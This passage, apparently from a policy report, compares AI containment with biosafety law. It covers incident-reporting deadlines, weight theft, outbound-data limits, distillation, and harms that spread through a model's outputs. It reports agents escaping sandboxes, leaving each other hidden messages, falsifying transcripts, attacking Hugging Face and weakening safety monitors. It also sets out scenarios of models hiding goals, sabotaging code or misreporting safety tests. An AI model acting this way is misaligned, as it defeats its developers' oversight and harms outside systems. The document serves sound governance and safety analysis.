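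Whether developers can build barriers that hold depends on the activity. It is reasonable to assume they can for offline pretraining, where the model cannot search for anything. For a highly capable agent with tools, the evidence from 2026 is against that assumption. EconoTimes drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face incident, that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

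A developer may still be able to make escapes rare, notice them within minutes and stop the model before it does much damage. Under this more modest premise, the emergency plan would be one of the main safeguards. The plan should name someone on duty at all hours who can stop any run without asking permission, and require regular drills, because an automatic shutdown that nobody has tested may fail, as one did in September. It should also say what the developer must establish before restarting. OpenAI's staff had no such condition to meet on 7 July, or at least none that required them to find out why the agents were leaving each other messages.

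AI containment has so far failed more often than the biological record might suggest, although the two records are hard to compare. OpenAI alone had several escapes within five months, but it has detailed logs of what its agents did, whereas a laboratory may never notice a leak. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the OpenAI incidents, while the pathogen escape in Beijing killed one person and the one in Lanzhou infected thousands.

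### Who has to be told, and when

The directive requires the operator to report an accident immediately, while AI rules generally allow more time. The European deadlines in the table come from the voluntary Code of Practice. The AI Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
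|---|---|---|
| Contained-use directive | Immediately | The competent authority, which warns affected countries |
| EU Code of Practice | Two to 15 days depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office or, in the urgent cases, a suitable public authority |
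| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state |

Fifteen days is a long time for an incident still going on. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days. A developer could discover such an attack on its first day and report it to California almost two weeks after it ended. But a company that must report within hours will know very little, and its best engineers may be busy stopping the agents. For dangerous models, the directive's approach seems better, with a short notice at once and a full analysis when the facts are clear.

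The event that starts a reporting deadline may matter more than the deadline's length. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public the next day. That was faster than any of the AI deadlines would have required if counted from 20 July. But public disclosure came eight weeks after 26 May, when agents reached the internet and, around the same time, an internal team noticed unauthorised access.

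A developer may also decide that it has nothing to report. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or injury, one from misused weights and the other from a loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. None of these three fits the Hugging Face incident.

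The remaining kind, which is a closer match, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The falsified transcripts might qualify. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the falsifications showed a materially higher risk. The directive's test is simpler, since a significant release counts if it *could* cause harm.

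The directive's duty to report new information about a risk also covers some warning signs, even if nothing has escaped. Under an equivalent AI rule, OpenAI would have had good reason to report the message board in May, and a very strong reason to report the takeover it discovered on 5 July. The authority could then have suspended the hacking tests before they resumed on 7 July, though it might not have acted within two days.

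An AI developer would find it harder than a laboratory to warn those who might be affected. A laboratory can give its emergency plan to the hospital next door, but an escaped agent can reach any organisation on the internet. Hugging Face became a target because the agents guessed that it held something useful. A developer could at least share its plan with national cybersecurity agencies and the large platforms that store code and data, and agree on a contact at each who will answer at night. After an escape, the authority could then pass on a warning before the developer knows exactly whom its agents attacked.

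A shared register of incidents would be fairly cheap and could help other developers avoid the same failures. California plans to publish yearly summaries of the incident reports it receives, without naming the companies. This protects trade secrets, but a yearly summary comes too late for a developer about to run a similar test. An AI register should include near misses and send reports to other developers within days, without technical details that would help an attacker.

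Companies will be reluctant to report near misses if each report leads to a fine or a bad headline. To address this problem in aviation, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 that lets American pilots report their own mistakes with some protection from penalties. A similar system for AI could have passed on OpenAI's observation in May that agents in separate sandboxes were leaving each other messages. Two months later, agents in the UK institute's tests did the same thing on the open internet.

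## Theft and copying of model weights

A developer that keeps its agents off the internet can still lose a model to a thief, who copies the weights and runs them elsewhere. Barriers that prevent accidents may not stop a thief, because a thief deliberately looks for the weakest one and may have an employee's password or be an employee.

### Biosafety and biosecurity

Laboratories distinguish biosafety, which prevents accidents such as a worker catching the disease under study, from biosecurity, which prevents people from stealing or misusing dangerous microbes. A locked door helps with both, but air filters are for biosafety and background checks are for biosecurity.

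The contained-use directive deals almost entirely with biosafety. Its risk assessment covers what the organism could do and how it might escape, but not who might want to steal it. The directive restricts access to laboratories at level 2 and above. It requires operators to keep adequate records, but not to check their employees' backgrounds or count their vials. Some European countries, including Denmark and France, have separate security rules for dangerous pathogens.

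Anderson-Samways and Acharya explain that under the US select agent programme, the licensing precedent described earlier, a registered laboratory needs both a biosecurity plan against theft, loss and unauthorised access and a biosafety plan against infection. It must also keep an inventory of the agents in its long-term storage, recording where they are and who has used them, and report any theft or loss immediately. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory needs at least three physical barriers and must keep assessing whether the people with access are trustworthy.

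Terrorism prompted many of these rules. In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, who had authorised access to the spores. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, better filters and locks would not have prevented the attack. In 2009 the laboratory also found more than 9,000 vials that its inventory did not list.

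### Stolen microbes and stolen weights

Counting a developer's copies of model weights never reveals that a thief has copied them, because the original stays in place. An inventory of bacteria has a similar weakness. It can show that a vial is missing, but it is less useful if a thief takes one drop and grows more from it. To detect the copying of weights, the developer has to monitor who reads the file and how much data leaves the building. Computer logs can record this in far more detail than a freezer's logbook, but a skilled intruder may be able to alter them.

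A copied file of model weights is identical to the original, and the thief can confirm this in minutes by comparing checksums, whereas a stolen laboratory culture can die in transit or mutate as it grows.

Someone who steals a pathogen needs a laboratory, the skill to grow it and a way to spread it, and risks infection, whereas a thief who steals weights needs computers and the model's architecture, which is the plan of its calculations. The American research organisation RAND (2024) thinks a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up half a terabyte if the thief stores each weight in four bits instead of the usual 16. That fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which a criminal could rent by the hour. Training such a model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

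After a microbe escapes, health workers can trace and isolate the people it has infected, as they did with SARS in Beijing. No known measure can recall stolen weights, because even if police seize a server, they can't prove that nobody has another copy.

The weights of a leading model have leaked irretrievably at least once, and RAND thinks a second leak arguably counts too. In early 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, a model from Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks came from copies that the developer had chosen to share. An outside evaluator that receives a developer's weights therefore needs security as strong as the developer's own.

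Weights are easier to guard than microbes in one respect, their size. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and that so much data is hard to move secretly. A microbial culture, by contrast, can be regrown from a speck too small to see.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees to a military takeover, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against other targets. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

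RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password, and logs of who had access |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, and security tests by outsiders |
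| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, and software that makes them hard to duplicate |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outbound data built into hardware |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervision of everyone with access |

These levels differ from the directive's containment classes, which reflect how much harm an activity could do. A security level reflects how strong an attacker the barriers can resist. RAND did not say which models need which level, so a regulator would have to decide. A model that can design a pandemic virus might need level 5, while an ordinary translation model might need only level 2.

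Level 3 is where protection against insiders begins. Researchers need to work with the weights, but very few need to be able to copy them. RAND suggests three arrangements:

- Staff use only functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
- Staff run any code they like on a computer that strictly limits how much data can leave it.
- Staff work freely on an isolated computer in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

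RAND would allow up to 100 people to use the second arrangement, up to 50 to use the third, and only 20 to copy the weights. Some of its experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or unworkable.

The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, but their views on the top two levels varied widely. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. This disagreement is hard to settle with evidence, because most such operations never become public. RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

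### Where developers stand in 2026

Anthropic designed its protections to guard against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report. The protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard that guarding against those attackers would require. Anthropic's protection is therefore close to RAND's level 3, except against the most sophisticated insiders.

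The company lists ten security controls, including limits on outbound data, two-person approval for access to weights, and a list of the only programs its computers may run. It blacked out its caveats on six of them without saying which six. This is understandable, since the caveats might help a thief, but without them the public cannot judge how well the controls work. An authority with the directive's powers could read the full version.

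Anthropic also reported in August that it had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access and screens its staff, but it does not state which of RAND's levels it meets or aims for. To compare the two companies, a regulator would need them to use the same scale.

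Anthropic seems to accept that the industry needs stronger protection. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that the company recommends guarding against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's security level 4. Reaching that level will be hard. Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than defences as models become more capable, and each new data centre gives attackers another place to try.

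People can also steal access to a model without copying its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its programming interface, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the model was running without its usual blocks on dangerous biology. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, shutting off access would not have recovered the model.

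### Standards in draft

Several groups are turning RAND's levels into standards, but none of these standards is binding yet. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The draft deals mainly with work that takes years, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features.

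Under the draft, the most dangerous models would run inside **weight enclaves**, small isolated networks that each occupy a single site and run only approved software. The enclaves would sit within a larger network that also has no outside connection. Researchers could use a model from that larger network but could not read its weights. The same barriers would help stop a model from copying itself out. Thiergart and colleagues treat such self-copying as a distinct form of insider threat, but their draft has no measures specifically for it.

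The draft sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper checks for those who have more access. It leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign state's spies. The select agent programme avoids much of this difficulty because the FBI does the checks. AI law could create a similar arrangement, though it would have to include an appeal process for employees. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and a badly run system might exclude people because of their nationality rather than evidence against them.

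Government standards are at an earlier stage, and a regulator that needed a binding list of security measures today would have to write its own. In July 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held a workshop with sessions on a RAND standard for level 3 and on the draft for level 5. NIST published its own first draft on the subject, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the same month. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes that draft as an analysis of threats and security gaps, with basic recommendations.

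### Limiting outbound data

Because model weights are so large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold them. For example, a model with half a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 100 days.

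A thief may not need the whole file. Models often still work fairly well with four bits per weight, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Many large models also have separate parts for different inputs, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. The table's last column uses a much stricter limit that RAND gives as an example for a single server.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabytes a day | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
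|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 100 days | 285 years |
| All the weights, at four bits each | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 25 days | 71 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 62.5 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 6 days | 18 years |

The 100 days can therefore shrink to about six, which might not give the developer enough time to notice. RAND advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its actual size. It suggests allowing less than 1% of the weights to leave in a year. For the one-terabyte model, that is under 10 gigabytes a year, so the daily limit in the example allows more than 365 times as much as RAND suggests.

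The limit must also apply to everyone's combined exports. If 50 researchers may each export one gigabyte a month, one dishonest researcher would need more than 20 years to take the four-bit copy, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if a hacker takes control of the software undetected. An inspector could check such a device much as a biosafety inspector checks a filter, and it would be harder for the developer to change than a permission setting.

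The limit works only if the useful output is much smaller than the model. Ten gigabytes holds about 1.7 billion words of plain text, which is plenty for a company's staff, but a chatbot with 100 million users would reach the limit after about 17 words per user. A low limit therefore suits internal use much better than hosted access, where the developer must rely more on checking what kind of data leaves. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for serving a model at level 5 that uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and strict separation between parts of the system.

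Even for internal use, the limit hinders some work. Developers increasingly train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Under the level 5 draft, any data above the limit would have to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make such training infeasible. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

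A limit on the network also leaves several other routes open:

- An employee can carry out a drive that contains the weights.
- A thief can attack a less protected copy, or intercept an approved transfer to a new data centre.
- A patient thief can stay below the limit for months if nobody is watching.
- An agent can do harm with very little data, since a stolen password takes up only a few bytes.
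- A researcher can explain to a competitor how the company trains its models.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) is about the last of these routes. Training methods can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and in some cases they could help someone else build a dangerous model. RAND therefore proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting these methods.

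### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In **distillation**, the competitor collects many of the model's answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model has different weights and learns mainly the abilities shown in those answers.

A rival of the insulin company can buy its insulin, work out the structure of the protein, design a gene for it and put that gene into different bacteria. The rival then has a strain that makes insulin, but not the company's strain. Someone who distils a model likewise gets only some of its abilities, often without its refusals.

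Distillation can be very cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train a small version of LLaMA. In a brief comparison, the trained model followed simple instructions about as well as the OpenAI model. It was still much weaker at harder tasks, partly because a small model cannot hold everything a large one has learned.

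Companies have since reported far larger efforts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The number of exchanges does not show how much they improved the developers' models, since each developer also had capable researchers and other training data.

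Anthropic counts distillation as successful if someone obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make a real improvement in a model's coding, hacking or biology abilities. A limit on outbound data would hardly hinder distillation. At a fairly long 100 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts would total one gigabyte, a tenth of the daily allowance in the example. The developer also cannot stop sending answers to customers, because it sells those answers.

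A developer can make its model's answers less useful for training other models. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. A smaller model also shortens many of the comments that Fable 5 writes between tool calls. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts. The defences clearly reduced those models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

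These defences make it harder for honest customers to see why an agent did something. Anthropic also expects that as it checks customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights will become relatively more attractive to anyone who wants the model without its safeguards.

Distillation is mainly a problem after release, because a developer's own staff are few and easier to monitor. It still matters during contained use if outsiders have access, as the data-labelling contractors did, or if a hacker copies stored answers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want companies to protect the outputs of their most dangerous models as well as the weights. An authority could attach conditions to its consent for a hosted release, such as checking customers' identities and looking for coordinated accounts. It should not treat every use of a model's answers in training as an attack,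 since developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones.

### Does theft turn contained use into release?

The theft of a dangerous model would count as an accident under the definition proposed earlier for AI, so the developer would have to tell the authority immediately, even if the thief had not yet used the model. Theft does not make the developer guilty of deliberate release, because the developer did not intend it.

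The consequences of a theft depend on what the thief does with the weights. A thief who posts them online deliberately releases the model, with the same practical result as if the developer had published it. An intelligence service might instead run the model only inside its own sealed data centre, which could meet the definition of contained use, although no authority would have approved it. The harm could still be severe, but far fewer people would have the model.

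The developer's duties should continue after a theft. Otherwise a company with poor security could escape the containment rules by losing its model. If only one thief has the weights, the remaining copies are still worth guarding because others may want them too. If anyone can download the weights, RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies, and the authority could relax the requirements to do so. The developer would still have to contain its own running agents, which might have passwords and permissions that the downloaded copies lack.

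The evidence supports the claim that developers can build barriers that keep out amateurs and many criminals, but not the most capable states, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own report. This weakness applies to every stage from pretraining onwards, including offline training, where the risk of an agent escaping is lowest.

A class system for AI could use RAND's levels as the separate security grade suggested earlier. The authority would set the minimum level for each kind of dangerous ability. The developer would need an accurate list of every copy of the weights, checks on the people who can access them, and regular tests in which trusted experts try to steal them. The same requirements would apply to evaluators and cloud providers that hold a copy.

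The developer would also need a plan for a successful theft. A laboratory's emergency plan can include vaccines and quarantine, but a developer can only reduce the harm that a stolen model could do. If someone stole a hacking model, for example, the developer could use its own copy to find the flaws the thief is likely to exploit and help software companies fix them. If the stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, companies that sell synthetic DNA would need to apply stricter checks, which could start much sooner if they were arranged before the theft.

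The authority's hardest decision would be whether to consent to work on a model that needs level 5 protection when nobody can yet provide it. Refusing might stop the most advanced work in its own country for several years while other countries continued. Consenting would mean accepting the risk of a theft that no later order could undo. The directive would favour refusal, because it requires the operator to have suitable barriers before class 4 work begins. A government that consented anyway should at least state publicly which thieves it expects the barriers to stop.

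## Effects of internal use that spread without the model

Even if nobody steals the weights and no agent touches an outside system, the model's work still leaves the company, because a developer gains little from a model whose work it never uses. The case for contained use assumes that harm comes from contact with the model. If the work itself can do serious harm, even perfect containment of the model won't prevent that harm.

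### Insulin and tryptophan

The contained-use directive does not need to cover insulin because medicines law applies once the insulin leaves the factory. In the EU, the company needs authorisation to sell the insulin, a qualified person must certify every batch, and the company must keep collecting reports of side effects.

Americans who took tryptophan in 1989 had much less protection, because shops sold it as a food supplement, which needed no approval before sale. Tryptophan is an amino acid that people took for sleep and mood, and the Japanese company Showa Denko made it with modified bacteria. Contaminated batches gave more than 1,500 people a painful disease of the muscles and blood, and at least 37 died. People could fall ill without coming into contact with the bacteria. The company had introduced a new strain and weakened a purification step around the same time, and investigators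 never settled which change was to blame.

No single law regulates a contained model's products the way medicines law regulates insulin. Such a law would be hard to write. An insulin company knows in advance which molecule it wants and can test every batch for it, but a developer may use the same model for tasks as different as writing software and looking for flaws in encryption.

### Research and successor models

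AI developers already use their models for much of the work of building the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did well at monitoring training runs for problems (79%) and badly at writing the code that runs finished models (25%).

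As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out, researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned not to assign tasks that agents fail at, the success rate would rise even if the agents got no better. People also still choose the research direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's agents did more of the implementation and experiments between January and August, but they rarely did high-level planning.

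METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether this help makes models improve faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Some speed-up therefore seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

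A successor model is more like a new bacterial strain that the old strain helped to design than like insulin, which cannot make new bacteria. Contained-use rules for AI would cover the successor from its first training run, so the developer would have to assess and contain it too. But flaws could still pass from the old model to the new one in ways that the developer's tests miss.

One route is training data that the old model wrote. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same original model on those lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals and a person reading them would have found nothing wrong. Harmful tendencies could pass on in the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models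 came from different original models, so a developer could reduce this risk by using data from an unrelated model.

The old model may also write the automatic tests that score its successor during training. If a test accepts a shortcut, such as deleting a failing check instead of fixing the program, the successor learns to take shortcuts, even if no one intended it. Safety research is a third route. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised internal model could manipulate it. If the old model helps test the new one and misreports the results, staff may remove barriers they should have kept.

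### Code in products and security systems

Some internal models exist mainly to write code for products. Stix and colleagues cite TestGen-LLM, a tool that Meta used only internally, to improve the automated tests for Instagram and Facebook. Engineers reviewed its suggestions and accepted 73% of them. Instagram users never interacted with the tool, but they relied on software it had helped test.

Human review catches many ordinary mistakes, but a deliberate flaw can be hard to see. In 2024, an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, after noticing that logins took about half a second longer. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years earning the maintainers' trust before adding the back door. A misaligned model used inside a company would start with much of the trust that Jia Tan had to earn.

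Reviewing only a sample of a model's code gives limited protection. Suppose experts check a random 5% of the model's changes and recognise every flaw they see. If the model plants 20 flaws in separate changes, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it plants a single flaw, the chance is 5%. Sampling is therefore better at detecting repeated sabotage than at stopping a single well-chosen attack.

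Code written by a model can also weaken containment. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report of 20 October, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent doesn't need internet access to do this, only permission to edit the company's code. The next model would then run under a weaker monitor, even if the first agent never left its sandbox.

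### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Knowledge is the hardest product of internal use to contain. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they existed long before the models did. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public, and the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected.

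The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The findings could spread without a model escaping, because a mathematician may be able to remember the main idea of an attack and explain it in conversation.

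Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other is on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them helped other researchers at little risk. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world is already moving to new cryptography and can test it before relying on it.

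The December findings concern cryptography that people still use, which makes secrecy more reasonable. The companies now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. A small hospital will probably need longer, and publishing the method would put it at risk until it has replaced its systems.

Secrecy also prevents outside cryptographers from checking a finding. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that checking can be difficult. Anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers a key, but a subtler speed-up, like the one against AES, may need a computer-checked proof and human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

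Even the news that a weakness exists has effects. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Other researchers and governments also learn from the news that a search is likely to succeed. The companies' best defence of their research is that someone else might have found the weaknesses first and told nobody. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't settle who should decide what to do with them. The joint statement mentions only the US government, although people everywhere rely on the same cryptography.

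### Apollo Research's two scenarios

Stix and colleagues, mostly from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, describe the two dangers of internal research mentioned earlier. The first is **loss of control through automated AI research**. In their example, a company asks a model to improve its research. The model cuts the cost of training by two thirds, so staff give it more computers and supervise it less. When ethics reviews and legal questions slow it down, it finds ways around them and gets better results, which its training rewards. Eventually it seeks power for its own sake and hides this from staff.

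Their arithmetic shows how quickly this could happen. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a third of the computing power. If AI help raised this to nine times a year, a year's progress at the old rate would take six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. If each new model sped up the research further, that time would keep shrinking, and staff would have less time to test each model before the next replaced it.

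The second scenario is **an unseen concentration of power**, and it doesn't require a misaligned model. A company improves its models very quickly through software alone, so outsiders see no unusual chip purchases. A few executives control the best model and use it for hacking, persuasion and strategy. Past coups needed many people to cooperate, any of whom could refuse or expose the plot, but this group could give much of the work to AI.

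The evidence for the assumptions behind these scenarios is uneven:

| Assumption | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Fairly good, though METR's estimates vary widely |
| A model keeps a secret goal for months | Models have deceived people to finish a task, but there is no public case of a lasting secret plan in internal use |
| Staff fail to notice | OpenAI missed some serious behaviour for days or weeks, but later found it |
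| A model turns its access into control of the company | None |
| Outsiders cannot see rapid progress | Mixed, because companies publish some figures and withhold others |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | None |

The first scenario needs all of the first four assumptions, so good evidence for one does not make the scenario likely. The speed-up may also be limited, for example because researchers with twice as many ideas cannot test them all with the same number of chips. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is among the sceptics about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

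In 2026 the leading companies delayed or restricted some models but kept releasing very capable ones, probably in part because they need customers to pay for their computers. So far, this contradicts Stix and colleagues' prediction for the second scenario, that companies might stop releasing their best models to keep an advantage. Outsiders' limited view of companies' internal work is a bigger problem. Anthropic let METR study its research but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

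In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Neither scenario has happened, but the lack of outside information makes it harder to tell how close either one is.

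### The benefits of internal use

A law that discouraged internal use would also prevent a lot of good work. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, and people often overstate what they would give up for something they like, but the answer suggests that researchers find the agents very useful.

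Some of this work makes AI safer. Agents did well at monitoring training runs, and models found the cryptographic weaknesses while there was still time to replace the affected systems. OpenAI counted 77% more contributions to safety and alignment research in September than in January. New staff and transfers from other teams explain part of that increase, so it doesn't measure what the agents added.

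### How much ordinary law covers

A developer could argue that a model's products need no special rules, because the law already regulates products regardless of who or what makes them. If a model helps to design a drug, the drug still has to pass clinical trials. A bank is responsible for its software whether a person or a model wrote it. A successor model falls under the AI Act and American state laws when the developer releases it.

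European law on software is also becoming stricter. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a new product liability directive treats software as a product, and people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to design them securely and fix their flaws. Its main duties are due to apply in December 2027.

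This argument is strong for most products. A regulator that knows how to test medical software can judge it better than an authority that inspects AI sandboxes. Liability also gives companies a reason to check a model's code carefully, while leaving the method to them.

Ordinary law works less well when nobody sells the product. The rules for release may never apply to a successor model that stays inside the company, or to the code that monitors it. Liability also applies only after the harm, and a company can't compensate everyone if one model has written the same flaw into thousands of programs.

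Protection is weakest against the spread of dangerous knowledge. American law does treat some knowledge as dangerous in itself. Since the 1940s, information about nuclear weapon design has been secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. Extending that rule to every dangerous discovery by a model would be drastic, because much of cryptography depends on researchers publishing attacks, and officials could use secrecy to hide mistakes.

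### Widening "contact" or regulating the products

Lawmakers could close these gaps by counting a model's outputs as contact with the model. The Cartagena Protocol comes close to this, because its definition of contained use also covers an organism's impact. Under such a rule, a single authority could examine everything that left the company, including knowledge and code that no product law covers.

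If effects that spread without the model counted as release, almost any useful internal work would become a release. If a model fixed a fault in a shopping app, the developer would need release consent for the repair. The authority would have to examine thousands of changes a day or approve them without review. The developer would also have less reason to keep its agents offline, because it would need release consent for a bug fix whether or not the agent had live internet access.

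The alternative is to define contact narrowly and regulate the products separately. This preserves a boundary that inspectors can check, and leaves medicines, software and released models to people who understand them. The drawback is that several authorities must work together, and a product may escape oversight by all of them, as tryptophan did. A software regulator may not know that the same model wrote the code in two products from different companies.

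Regulating internal use separately from release is the better choice, provided that the containment rules also control a few of the routes by which a model's effects leave the company. The developer should record which internal models contributed to each product and each successor model. If someone later found that a model had planted flaws, the developer could use these records to trace its work and warn customers. The records would be imperfect, because staff rewrite a model's code and mix it with their own.

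The developer should not rely only on the old model to evaluate its successor. People, or a model with a different origin, should repeat the most important safety tests. This would slow research, and unrelated models can miss the same problems, but it would make one model's flaw less likely to affect both the successor and the tests.

Developers should have a separate duty to report dangerous findings immediately to a public body, which would decide with the developer whom to warn and when to publish. That body should be responsible for defence and have a deadline for acting. The US National Security Agency once kept a flaw in Windows secret for years to use in its own spying. Hackers leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in 2017, and within weeks other attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.
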